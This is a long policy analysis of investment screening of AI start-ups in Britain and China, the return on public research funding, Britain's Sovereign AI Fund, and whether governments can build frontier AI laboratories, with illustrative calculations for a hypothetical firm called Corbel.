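China's 2021 measures cover investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Meta had bought a company registered in Singapore, but Beijing treated the deal as the purchase of a Chinese business. O'Melveny, an American law firm, notes that the order names the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, which let officials disregard where the company was registered. The firm believes that moving a company's seat abroad will not protect it if its core technology, founders or research facilities came from mainland China or still have ties there.

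Beijing's view has some merit. Engineers in China had built the product, partly with Chinese money, and the company had moved to Singapore only five months before the sale. But on O'Melveny's reading, a company that leaves China can never be sure it is outside Chinese authority, because moving doesn't change where its technology came from. It also doesn't find out until a buyer has paid. Singapore had no part in the decision, even though the company had chosen to operate under its laws.

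Two founders were in China and could not leave, which probably mattered more than legal theory. Tencent and the other former shareholders also had reasons to cooperate, since they do much of their business there. Meta's social networks do not operate in mainland China, but Chinese exporters buy a lot of advertising on them. Beijing could therefore put pressure on each party and did not need a Singapore court to enforce anything.

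Britain could not easily copy this. Its Act covers foreign companies that work in Britain or supply customers there, so a minister could order a similar sale to be reversed. But the government cannot hold a founder in the country to make a merger fail, and an American buyer with few assets in Britain might resist the order.

### Why a completed deal is hard to reverse

The day after the order, Gordon (2026) wrote in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that it was not clear how Meta could unwind the purchase. Returning the shares is the simple part, but someone still has to pay for them. Venture funds normally pass sale proceeds on to their own investors, so they may have to raise the money again.

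Customers had also kept using Manus while Meta owned it. The company said it would delete data certain users had generated since 29 December, citing regulations in particular jurisdictions, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Those users had until 23 August to save their work.

Knowledge is the hardest thing to return when a government undoes an acquisition. Meta's engineers had access to Manus's staff and methods for five months, and no order can erase what they learned. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) linked the decision to Chinese concern about the transfer of advanced technology. If China aimed to prevent that transfer, the order came too late to prevent all of it.

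Manus was also fairly easy to separate, because it ran largely on other developers' models and had its own brand and subscribers. Even so, the announcement of its independence came three and a half months after the order. If Corbel had trained a frontier model, its buyer could copy the weights in an afternoon. A minister could order the buyer to delete them, but would struggle to confirm that no copy remained or that the buyer's next model had been developed without them. This is the best argument for requiring notice before a deal completes, even though it adds months of delay.

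### Ways around the rules

A buyer can hire an AI firm's staff and license its technology without buying the firm. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a Californian start-up, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. Inflection's investors got their money back, and the company continued in a different business. In September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor.

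Security screening would catch only part of such a deal. The British Act covers assets as well as companies, including ideas, information and techniques, so a minister could call in a licence to use Corbel's weights. This power has been used before, since the blocked graphene venture also concerned assets. But nobody has to notify the government of an asset deal, and no screening law can stop 30 engineers from resigning and taking jobs with the licensee. If a start-up's value is mostly in its researchers, such a deal would escape screening almost completely.

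A firm can also move abroad before it is sold. British start-ups often put an American holding company on top of the British one because American investors prefer it. This can currently require notifying the government if the firm works in a listed area, even when the shareholders stay the same. The government plans to exempt some internal reorganisations but, according to Baker McKenzie, has not yet explained which. If the exemption covers new foreign parents, a firm could add one without review and move its laboratory abroad later. Once the firm did no listed work in Britain, a buyer would not have to notify the government, although a minister could still call in the sale if the firm kept British customers.

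An investor can also stay below the thresholds. The American company could buy 24% of Corbel and sign contracts that give it a board seat, first refusal on any sale and the exclusive right to supply computing power. Shoosmiths' *The National Security and Investment Act 2021* explains that a holding of up to 25% generally falls outside the Act unless its votes can carry or block resolutions. A minister could still call in the deal on the ground that it gives the buyer material influence over Corbel's policy, but would first have to hear about it, and contracts between private companies are rarely public. CFIUS handles this better because it looks at the rights that come with a stake.

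Officials do find some un-notified deals. They called in six last year, and three of those ended in a final order, compared with six of the 54 notified deals they called in. Officials presumably pursue only the un-notified deals that already look worrying, so the high rate is weak evidence of how many they miss.

### What screening costs

In Britain, the direct burden is mostly delay. A straightforward notified deal now takes about two months to clear, according to Paul, Weiss. If Corbel spends £1 million a month and cannot use the buyer's money until the deal closes, it needs another £2 million to last that long. A large company would hardly notice, but a start-up that is nearly out of cash might have to accept a lower price from a buyer who can close sooner.

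Buyers who never make an offer are harder to count. Baker McKenzie suggests that China's falling share of call-ins may mean Chinese investors have lost interest in Britain, and Goodwin suggests that companies may be avoiding risky deals altogether. In either case, the official figures would make the law look less strict than it is.

Economists have tried to measure this deterrence by comparing sectors before and after governments began to screen them. Eichenauer and Wang (2024), in *Mild Deglobalization*, found that cross-border acquisitions fell in the affected sectors, though not dramatically. Frattaroli (2020), in *Does Protectionist Anti-Takeover Legislation Lead to Managerial Entrenchment?*, studied a 2014 French decree that extended screening to industries such as energy and telecoms. Shares in the newly covered companies fell on the announcement, presumably because investors saw less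 chance of a generous foreign bid. Frattaroli did not find that managers worked less hard once they were better protected from takeover.

Both studies are mainly about established companies. A start-up has more to lose, because its investors usually depend on a sale. The effect on its value depends on how likely investors think a block is. Suppose they see a 30% chance that Corbel will attract a foreign bid of £500 million, and expect £300 million from the best British bidder. Blocking the foreign bid would cost them £200 million.

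| Chance that the government blocks the foreign bid | Expected loss to Corbel's owners today |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000, close to Britain's overall rate last year | £60,000 |
| 1 in 20 | £3 million |
| 1 in 2 | £30 million |

At Britain's present rate the loss is trivial, so the Act should not be blamed for a shortage of venture capital. Regularly stopping American purchases of AI firms would make the loss larger, because it would push the odds towards the bottom of the table.

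### Did the Manus order deter founders?

The order gave Chinese founders good reason to reconsider selling to an American company. In April the NDRC also said it would examine foreign investment in Chinese AI firms much more closely, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. But no reliable count exists of founders who have changed their plans. A founder who quietly drops the idea of a foreign sale leaves no record, and one who still wants that option may register the company in Singapore or California from the start. The order could therefore keep existing firms in China while encouraging new ones to start elsewhere, and it will take years of company registrations to tell which effect is larger.

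Manus's recovery is some evidence against the gloomier predictions. After losing the sale to Meta, it raised more than $500 million within two months of announcing its independence, and it plans to hire both in China and abroad, according to China Money Network. However, the investors named in the October round all have long-standing Chinese businesses, whereas Silicon Valley funds helped pay for Manus's early growth. Manus was also already famous and had a large income, so its success is very weak evidence of how easily a founder with only a prototype could replace American money with Chinese money.

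## Does public money in early research pay if foreign investors buy the results?

Taxpayers have usually been funding a British AI start-up for years before private investors look at it. They paid for the founders' doctorates and the university laboratory where the idea began, and sometimes for the computers it first ran on. If the idea works, the company needs hundreds of millions of pounds to grow, and much of that comes from abroad because few British funds can invest that much. The foreign investors get shares in return, and one may eventually buy the whole firm.

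When foreign investors buy a company built on British-funded research, most of the profits go abroad. But governments fund research mainly for its spillovers, and many of those remain after a sale. A research grant can therefore be worth the money even if the state earns nothing from the company. Buying shares is harder to justify, because the state has to make money on them or keep something in the country that would otherwise have left.

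### What stays at home after a sale

Suppose an American company buys Corbel, the imaginary British firm, for £400 million. Corbel's British founders and staff own 30% of it, so they receive £120 million. If the government taxes their gains at 24%, it collects about £29 million, which may well be more than it spent on Corbel's research. It usually collects nothing from foreign shareholders, and some British backers will owe nothing because they used the tax reliefs for investing in start-ups.

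Corbel's engineers keep their skills. As long as they work in Britain, they pay tax on their wages there and train the people around them, and a few will start their own companies. Anything Corbel or its founders' university published stays available to everyone.

The buyer gets Corbel's future profits, control of the firm and everything Corbel kept secret. The secrets matter more in AI than they did ten years ago, because the leading laboratories now publish far less about their best models. If Corbel trained a model on a public supercomputer, the weights belong to Corbel and pass to the buyer with the company. A government that wants to keep benefiting from its spending after a sale should therefore favour training people, open research and public data. If it helps pay for a company's private model, it has a good reason to ask for shares.

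### Estimates of the return to public research

*The Economic Significance of the UK Science Base* (Haskel, Hughes and Bascavusoglu-Moreau, 2014) relates productivity growth in British industries to public spending on research. It estimates that an extra £1 of this spending raises private-sector output by about 20p in every later year. The estimate rests on correlations over a fairly short period, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

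The 20p estimate counts only output in Britain, in years when foreign companies were buying many British technology firms, so it already reflects any output lost because those sales moved work abroad. It does not subtract the profits that foreign owners took home, because the output of a factory or laboratory in Britain counts as British whoever owns it.

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, took a broader approach using American figures. Their basic formula is:

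benefit per dollar = (g ÷ r) ÷ s

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person that comes from innovation, r is the discount rate (how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed) and s is the share of national income spent on research and development. America spends about 2.7% of its income on research and development, and income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If research causes all of that growth, one year's research raises income by 1.8% permanently. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent rise is worth 36% of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives a benefit of about $13 for each dollar spent.

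Research does not cause all growth, and its results take years to spread. Jones and Summers allowed for this and still found it hard to get the estimated return below $4 per dollar. Their figure is an average across private and public research, so a minister cannot use it to predict the return on the next grant. It also fits Britain less well than America. Britain does only a few per cent of the world's research and takes most of its new technology from abroad, so its economy would keep growing for some time even if British research stopped.

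Britain spends far more on research than on shares in AI firms. The 2025 Budget gave UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder, £38.6 billion, according to City AM's *Autumn Budget*. That included £9 billion for priority fields such as AI and quantum computing. Another £7 billion was to help innovative companies grow and stay in Britain. The £500 million Sovereign AI fund is equivalent to little more than 1% of the research budget, so the country's total return will depend much more on the grants than on the fund.

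Grants can also help start-ups directly. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied small American companies that applied to the Department of Energy for grants of about $150,000. Officials ranked the applicants, and Howell compared those just above the cut-off with those just below it, who were probably very similar. Winning a grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. The department's second-stage grants, worth up to $1 million, had much less effect. This suggests that public money helps most before private investors can tell whether an idea works.

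### When the state acts as a venture capitalist

The best-known evidence on government venture capital is *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* by Brander, Du and Hellmann (2015). It used records from 2000 to 2008 in 25 countries to compare companies with private venture funding, government venture funding or both.

Companies with both government and private venture funding raised more money than those with private funding alone, and far more than those with government funding alone. They were also more likely to reach a stock-market listing or a sale, largely because they had raised more. Markets with more government venture capital had more venture-funded companies and more funding per company, so public money seemed mostly to add to private money rather than replace it. A 2010 version of the paper found that companies with a moderate share of government funding did better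 than those with only private funding, while companies with a large share did worse.

The study compares companies that investors had already chosen, so part of the advantage of mixed funding may come from governments joining private funds in the most promising deals. The results support the view that mixed funding builds companies that somebody wants to buy. But the study counts any sale as a success, and a British minister worried about losing the next DeepMind would consider some of those sales failures.

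### Britain's Sovereign AI fund

The British government launched its fund in April 2026 with £500 million. The government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* describes the fund as a venture capital investor "with the muscle of the state behind it".

The Sovereign AI Fund usually invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company, according to its website, although a summary on the same site gives a maximum of £20 million. It also offers research awards and contracts of up to £10 million. Companies that receive an investment get visa decisions within one working day and ten free visas for researchers. The fund focuses on five fields: computing hardware, new kinds of AI model, health, scientific discovery, and safety testing. For models, it looks for approaches that do not need the budgets of the biggest technology companies, so it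 is not trying to fund a direct rival to OpenAI.

Start-ups can also apply for up to a million hours on public supercomputers' GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. That is about six weeks on 1,000 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the full award provides about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly one seventieth of California's threshold for a frontier model. At £2 per GPU-hour, it would cost £2 million. The award is large for a young company with a specialised model but very small by a frontier laboratory's standards.

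In its first three months, the fund received more than 200 applications for this computing time, totalling over 67 million GPU hours, according to the Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Meeting all of them would take all 5,448 GPUs in Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI supercomputer, about 17 months. In June the fund doubled the time available to start-ups.

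Free computing time alone would give the state no share in a company's success, so the fund negotiated a right of first refusal with several recipients. This lets it invest in a company's later funding rounds before the company offers them to others. The right costs the state little, because the fund can see what the company does with the computers before buying shares. But it covers only new investment, so the fund cannot use it to stop a foreign takeover.

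The fund took its first equity stake in Callosum, a London company whose software makes different types of chip work together. Six other companies received computing time: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Cursive's founders came from DeepMind. Prima Mente builds biological models for research on brain diseases such as Alzheimer's.

The fund's fifth stake, announced on 30 July, was in the chip designer OLIX, which investors valued at more than $1 billion. By then the fund had backed 11 companies by buying shares or providing computing time. The UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* describes them all as "firmly anchored in the UK" because each has its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large share of its staff there. This test is weak because a company needs to meet only one of the four criteria. Odyssey, for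 example, has British founders and a British research team but also operates in California.

The same announcement claims that winning 5% of a trillion-dollar market for AI chips would bring Britain $50 billion in revenue. Most chip designers pay other companies, usually in Asia, to make their chips, so a good part of that revenue would go abroad. The wages and profits left in Britain would be worth having but much smaller than $50 billion.

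It is also hard to tell how much the fund's money adds. OLIX had already raised $220 million earlier in the year, and its new round was worth at least $100 million, not counting the benefits of state backing. If private investors would have supplied the fund's portion anyway, OLIX has no more money than it would have had without the fund, and the state just owns some of the shares. The visas and computing time may help more, because private investors cannot easily provide visas and charge a lot for computing time.

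### Kyle's evidence and the change of prime minister

On 7 July 2026 Peter Kyle, then business secretary, told MPs that the state would take more equity stakes through the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank. He said the stakes would also be riskier, with "the risk threshold going higher and higher", but he did not promise larger ones (transcript in Business and Trade Committee, *The work of the Department for Business and Trade*, 2026).

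Kyle worried most that successful British start-ups move to America for its capital and regulation. He rejected comparisons with the 1970s, when in his view governments had used public money to prevent modernisation. He also asked the MPs to imagine how much it would help him in trade talks if Nvidia were British. A fund's accounts don't record this bargaining power, and a foreign takeover would end most of it.

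Kyle was also interested in using the state as a customer. He suggested that companies that had passed the bank's checks should get a faster route to government contracts. The bank had invested in Kraken, Oxford Quantum Circuits and the self-driving company Wayve. Wayve, valued at £11 billion, had grown from 300 to 1,500 staff in five years. Much of its money came from foreign investors such as SoftBank, Nvidia and Microsoft, but it has not been taken over and has kept its headquarters in London.

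Andy Burnham became prime minister thirteen days after this evidence (The Irish Times, *Andy Burnham wastes no time in purging his government of Starmer allies*, 2026). He dismissed Kyle the same day (Young, *Peter Kyle sacked, leaving SME late payment law without its champion*, 2026). Two days later the new government broke up the technology department, which had launched the fund, and moved AI strategy to the Cabinet Office. It also gave the business department closer links to the British Business Bank (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

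The policy survived the change of government. The OLIX investment came ten days after Burnham took office, but officials had probably agreed most of it under the old government. The better evidence is the £100 million competition that the government added in August for AI start-ups that could improve public services, according to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The competition is close to what Kyle wanted from procurement.

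The new chancellor, John Healey, then gave the fund more money in his October Budget, telling MPs that "nowhere is the necessary role for the state clearer than in AI" (Koopman, *Budget 2026*, 2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put the increase at £60 million, or 12%. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026) put the same increase at £140 million, or 28%.

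Three investments followed in November. Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines, received money and computing time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026). The second investment was in the chip designer Fractile, alongside the British Business Bank. The third was in Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI. Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, but the state's contribution is undisclosed, according to Wraight's *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (2026).

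Fractile, a British chip company and the most surprising of the three, raised more than £500 million at a valuation of over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). *The Telegraph* reported before the announcement that the fund was investing "hundreds of millions of pounds", according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. That is hard to reconcile with the fund's usual limit of £10 million, and would mean that one company took at least two-fifths of the original fund. The newspaper may have included the British Business Bank's money, or it may have been wrong. The private investors included CapitalG, which belongs to Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, so Alphabet and the British state are now both shareholders in Fractile.

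### What a £10 million stake can earn

Suppose the fund pays £10 million for 10% of Corbel, which values the company at £100 million. Corbel then raises money four more times, each time selling new shares that make up a fifth of the company. As in the imagined DeepMind rounds, earlier shareholders keep about 41% of what they held, so the fund's 10% becomes 4.1%.

| What happens to Corbel | The fund's share | What the fund receives |
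|---|---|---|
| It fails | Any | Nothing |
| It sells for £400 million after four rounds | 4.1% | £16 million |
| It sells for £400 million before any further round | 10% | £40 million |
| It grows to £20 billion after four rounds | 4.1% | £819 million |

Fifty such stakes would use up the original £500 million. If one company reaches £20 billion and the other 49 fail, the fund makes a profit of £319 million. If that company is instead sold for £400 million after four rounds, the fund loses £484 million. It would need 31 sales of that size to break even.

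An early sale therefore harms the fund much more than an ordinary failure, because the fund expects failures and relies on one or two enormous successes to pay for them. Still, £400 million would be a fair price if Corbel had only a 1 in 50 chance of reaching £20 billion. If the owners are selling too cheaply, the state might be better placed than a private fund to hold out for a higher price, because it has no deadline for returning investors' money.

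Interest makes even the good outcome less impressive. If the government borrowed £500 million at 4.5% and waited 12 years for a return, it would owe £848 million. The return from one £20 billion company would fall just short of that, but two additional sales at £400 million would make up the difference.

The example also gives the fund a better entry price than it can have had in some of its actual deals. A £10 million cheque buys much less of a company that is already valuable:

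| Company | Valuation | What £10 million buys | Value of that stake if the company reaches £20 billion, with no further dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbel | £100 million | 10% | £2 billion |
| Agon | $450 million | About 2.9% | About £580 million |
| OLIX | More than $1 billion | At most 1.3% | At most £260 million |
| Fractile | More than £5 billion | At most 0.2% | At most £40 million |

At Fractile's valuation, an investment of the usual size could never repay the fund, even if the company became one of the largest in Britain. The fund must either invest earlier, when it is harder to pick good companies, or invest much more in each company. The launch announcement also includes £282 million for supporting start-ups' research, but it is unclear whether this is part of the £500 million. If it is, only £218 million remains for buying shares, enough for 21 stakes of £10 million, not counting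 the Budget increase.

### What barring foreign bidders would do

The government could try to prevent early sales by barring foreign bidders, but that would also reduce what investors pay for a start-up. Suppose investors expect to sell Corbel for £300 million on average, allowing for the chance of failure, and need to triple their money to make up for the risk and the wait. They will value it at £100 million today. If a ban on foreign bidders cuts the expected price by a fifth, to £240 million, they will value it at £80 million.

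To raise £10 million, Corbel's founders would then have to give up 12.5% of the company instead of 10%. The founders and any earlier shareholders bear the loss. The new investors are no worse off, because they pay less for a company that is worth less. Some founders will accept the loss, but others will start their companies in California or stay in well-paid jobs at Google, and the research that taxpayers paid for will produce fewer British firms.

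The state's fund could even appear to gain. Its £10 million would now buy 12.5% of Corbel, which four funding rounds would dilute to 5.1%. If Corbel still reached £20 billion, that stake would be worth about £1.02 billion instead of £819 million. But the extra £205 million would come from the founders, and the fund would have fewer good companies to choose from.

The one-fifth cut is an assumption, and it is far larger than any cut Britain's present screening is likely to cause. The actual size would depend mostly on how many of the serious bidders were foreign.

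### Conditions that might keep more value at home

The government can also attach terms to its support or provide some of the later funding itself. For the comparison below, suppose Corbel's four later rounds value it at £300 million, £1 billion, £3 billion and £8 billion, and it sells a 20% stake in each, raising £2.46 billion in total.

| Measure | Cost to the state | Cost to the firm | Who is most likely to refuse |
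|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment on a foreign sale | Administration | Part of the sale price | Buyers, who will offer less |
| Golden share | No cash, but a lower value for its own stake | A lower valuation in every later round | Foreign venture funds |
| Follow-on funding | £246 million to keep 10% of Corbel | Very little | The Treasury |
| Pension capital | Little directly, as savers carry the risk | Very little | Pension trustees |

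Repayment is the easiest of these to add to a grant. If Corbel had received £2 million of computing time and had to repay three times that on a foreign sale, it would owe £6 million. That charge is 1.5% of a £400 million price, so it would recover the public money without stopping the deal. Israel has long had a stricter rule, under which a company that took state research grants and then moves the know-how abroad can owe up to six times what it received. A charge large enough to prevent a sale would work much like a ban, and early investors would allow for it in the same way.

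If the government held a golden share, every later investor would have to consider whether a future minister might use it to keep Corbel in Britain. An American fund choosing between Corbel and a similar company in San Francisco would probably ask for a lower price or decide not to invest. The Sovereign AI Fund also promises to invest on "market terms", and private investors do not normally get a veto over where a company has its offices. Demanding one would make the fund less attractive to founders. A veto makes more sense for a company whose service the country could not quickly replace, such as a supplier to the armed forces.

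Follow-on funding avoids most of these objections, because founders rarely mind when an existing shareholder wants to invest more. To keep its 10% through all four rounds, the fund would have to buy a tenth of the new shares each time, at a total cost of £246 million. If Corbel reached a value of £20 billion, the fund's stake would be worth £2 billion, compared with £819 million if the fund had stopped after its first investment. The extra £246 million would have bought shares worth about £1.18 billion. But the fund would have put half its money into one company, most of it before anyone could be sure of the outcome. A £500 million fund could do this for only one or two companies. A Treasury official could also reasonably ask why taxpayers should take a risk that private investors are willing to take.

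Pension funds have much more money. In 2025, 17 large British pension providers pledged to put 5% of their main funds into British private investments by 2030. The government expected this to bring in about £25 billion. If pension funds bought half of the new shares in Corbel's four rounds, they would spend £1.23 billion, or about 5% of that money. They would own about 30% of the company, and their stake would be worth £5.9 billion if Corbel's value reached £20 billion. The gain would go to British savers even if an American company later bought Corbel.

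Pension trustees, however, have a legal duty to their members, not to the British technology industry. They will want to spread the money over many investments, and some will object to venture funds' high fees. If the government forces them to invest, savers will bear any losses. The £25 billion also has to cover property, infrastructure and every other type of private company, and it is about half of what Anthropic raised in its May 2026 round. Pension money might therefore keep more of a company like Wayve in British ownership, but it could not pay for a frontier laboratory.

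## Can a government build a frontier AI laboratory of its own?

A government that cannot keep a frontier firm in the country could train models itself, in a laboratory it funds and runs. Several governments have already funded large models, and some were good for their time, though none matched the best private ones. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach "public AI", meaning models that anyone can use and that public bodies fund, provide and govern.

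### The case for a public laboratory

The spillover argument for research grants also supports a public laboratory. In *A New National Purpose* (2023), Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, are most concerned with research on AI safety. They think companies concentrate too much on large language models because those are the easiest to sell. They want the state to fund other designs that people could understand and control more easily. Once such a design was found, every developer could copy it, so no single company has much reason to pay for the search.

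Public laboratories can also be more open. Companies that release model weights usually keep the training data to themselves, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model solved a test problem or had seen the answer in training. A public laboratory can publish the data, the code and the failed experiments.

Governments also need people who can test private models without relying on the developer's word. Vincent and colleagues argue that building models gives officials practical experience they would not get from regulating. This seems right, since someone who has trained a large model knows better where to look for problems.

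The June 2026 access ban strengthened the case for an AI supply that no foreign owner can withdraw. But a public laboratory would still need foreign hardware. In the European Commission presentation *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure*, Ceccarelli (2026) puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI hardware at about 100%. A ban on new chips would leave the laboratory further behind each year.

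### How far behind are governments?

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 of the largest AI computers. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and companies' true share is probably higher because government machines are easier to find.

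The most expensive public supercomputers, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each. In March 2025, El Capitan had 22% of the computing power of Colossus, the largest company-owned supercomputer, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI. The computing power of leading company supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for public ones. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

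Pilz and colleagues projected that the largest system would need 600 megawatts by June 2026, but companies built faster. By September 2026, xAI's Colossus 2 had about 946 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's ranking of the largest data centres.

The EU plans up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. They should start operating about 18 months after the EU picks the winners in early 2027.

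| System | Chips | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, US government | 38,000 | $600 million | 2022 |
| Colossus, xAI | 200,000 | $7 billion, hardware only | March 2025 |
| All seven European gigafactories | At least 600,000 | About €30 billion | From late 2028 |
| Largest single system, if past growth continues | 800,000 | $50 billion, hardware only | June 2028 |

Chips improve every year, so counts from different years are only roughly comparable. The last two rows are close enough in time to compare, and they suggest that the seven European sites together would have fewer chips than one leading private system.

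The €30 billion is also about what Google's parent company plans to spend on capital investment in two months of 2026. Much of Google's money goes to search, cloud services and other products, but Europe's sites will have many users too. The public share is €10 billion, and private investors are expected to supply the rest. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, according to Open Future, and member states should match it. Most of the remainder depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed.

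Industry-led consortia will build and run these sites, and the EU and member states will buy computing time, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The sites will therefore not be public laboratories. The promise to buy from EuroHPC, the body through which European countries jointly pay for supercomputers, makes it easier for a consortium to borrow, but the state gets only a contract for computing time, not a model.

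### What have public models achieved?

The computing power used to train a model can be estimated from two published numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from, each a little shorter than a word on average.

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. The model had 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10^24 operations. It was the largest open model at the time, and its developers ranked it between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had come out six months earlier. The institute trained it on chips rented from Amazon, so an American company could have stopped the work. The institute's later models were much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters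 by mid-2025.

Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and trained it on a publicly owned machine. The developers released it in September 2025 and published the training data and methods as well as the weights. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. The final run took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly £12 million at £2 an hour, excluding salaries and experiments. Apertus performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, then 14 months old, on general language tests, but was weaker at mathematics and code.

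| Public model | Its training operations | Leading private model | Its training operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | GPT-4, March 2023 | About 2 × 10^25 | About 5 |
| Apertus 70B, September 2025 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Grok 4, July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | About 80 |

The figures for the private models are Epoch AI's estimates. Two public models from different countries are too few to establish a trend, but the gap fits the data on supercomputers.

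Computing power does not fully explain why Apertus performed worse than other models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about half as many operations as Apertus, and V3 was much better at mathematics and code. DeepSeek's engineers were exceptionally good at getting results from limited hardware. The Swiss team also left out websites whose owners had objected to AI training, which many companies do not do. A government that bought more chips without hiring better engineers might therefore be disappointed.

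Europe's next attempt began in June 2026, when the Commission chose a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026)). The competition called for a model with at least 400 billion parameters and offered up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*.

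If EuroHPC's machines equal 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the number Pilz and colleagues counted for the whole EU in March 2025, EUROPA would get the equivalent of 1,250 chips. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, they would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in a year. Newer European machines might double that. Either way, EUROPA would have more computing power than was used to train Apertus or DeepSeek V3, and could produce a very useful model. But it would have less than Meta used to train its largest Llama model in 2024, and the competition aimed to outperform the state of the art.

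### Cost, pay and politics

In 2023, Blair and Hague used DeepMind's budget of about £1 billion a year as a yardstick for a British laboratory's budget. If the cost of competing at the frontier has since grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, as Woodward and Rogoyski estimate, an equally competitive laboratory would now cost between £8 billion and £43 billion a year. UK Research and Innovation has about £10 billion a year for all subjects. Electricity is a further obstacle in Europe, where it can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to a Commission report quoted in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

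Two hundred researchers on £500,000 each would cost £100 million a year, far less than the computers. Setting their pay would still be difficult, because £500,000 is several times what a British prime minister earns but well below what the best-known researchers can get from a company. Some will accept less for the freedom to publish. Blair and Hague point to Mila, a partly publicly funded institute in Montreal that does first-rate research. But Mila has never had to train a frontier model, which takes hundreds of engineers whom companies also want.

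Public purchasing is slow. EuroHPC opened the gigafactory competition in July 2026 with a November deadline, then moved it to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributed the extension to a lack of bids, but it was announced three weeks before the original deadline, and consortia often submit at the last moment. In November, EuroHPC's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for the smaller sites until February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that bidders for the larger sites then got until 30 December.

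Companies seem to want the contracts. Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid in November (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). But Europe will need more than two years to get from the call to a working site, whereas xAI says it installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in 122 days, helped by using an existing factory building.

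Research partnerships move slowly too. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) interviewed a member of AI Singapore, a national programme run from a university, who described the bureaucracy of agreeing on the scope of each partnership. Most outside contributions needed a contract.

Ministers will also want to influence the projects they fund. The EU expects the gigafactories to be in at least seven member states, which makes it easier for governments to agree but divides the chips that a single frontier training run might need. Public projects are also more exposed to elections than private laboratories, which can change their plans just as abruptly but usually for other reasons. Britain promised £900 million for a supercomputer in 2023, cancelled it after a change of government in 2024 and announced a £750 million replacement in 2025.

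The last objection is that a public laboratory could displace private work. France's Mistral runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres and sells models to businesses. A free public model of similar quality would take some of its customers, and a laboratory that hired a few hundred engineers in Paris would probably take some of its staff. The harm would be much smaller if the laboratory recruited abroad and worked on things Mistral does not sell. A good reason for the gigafactories' design is that renting computing time to everyone avoids most of the problem.

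### Sentinel

Blair and Hague called their proposed national laboratory Sentinel. It would mainly develop ways to test and control the most capable models. It would also advise governments on coming developments and look for designs that are easier to interpret. They wanted it to understand the frontier, but to advance it only if safety improved as well.

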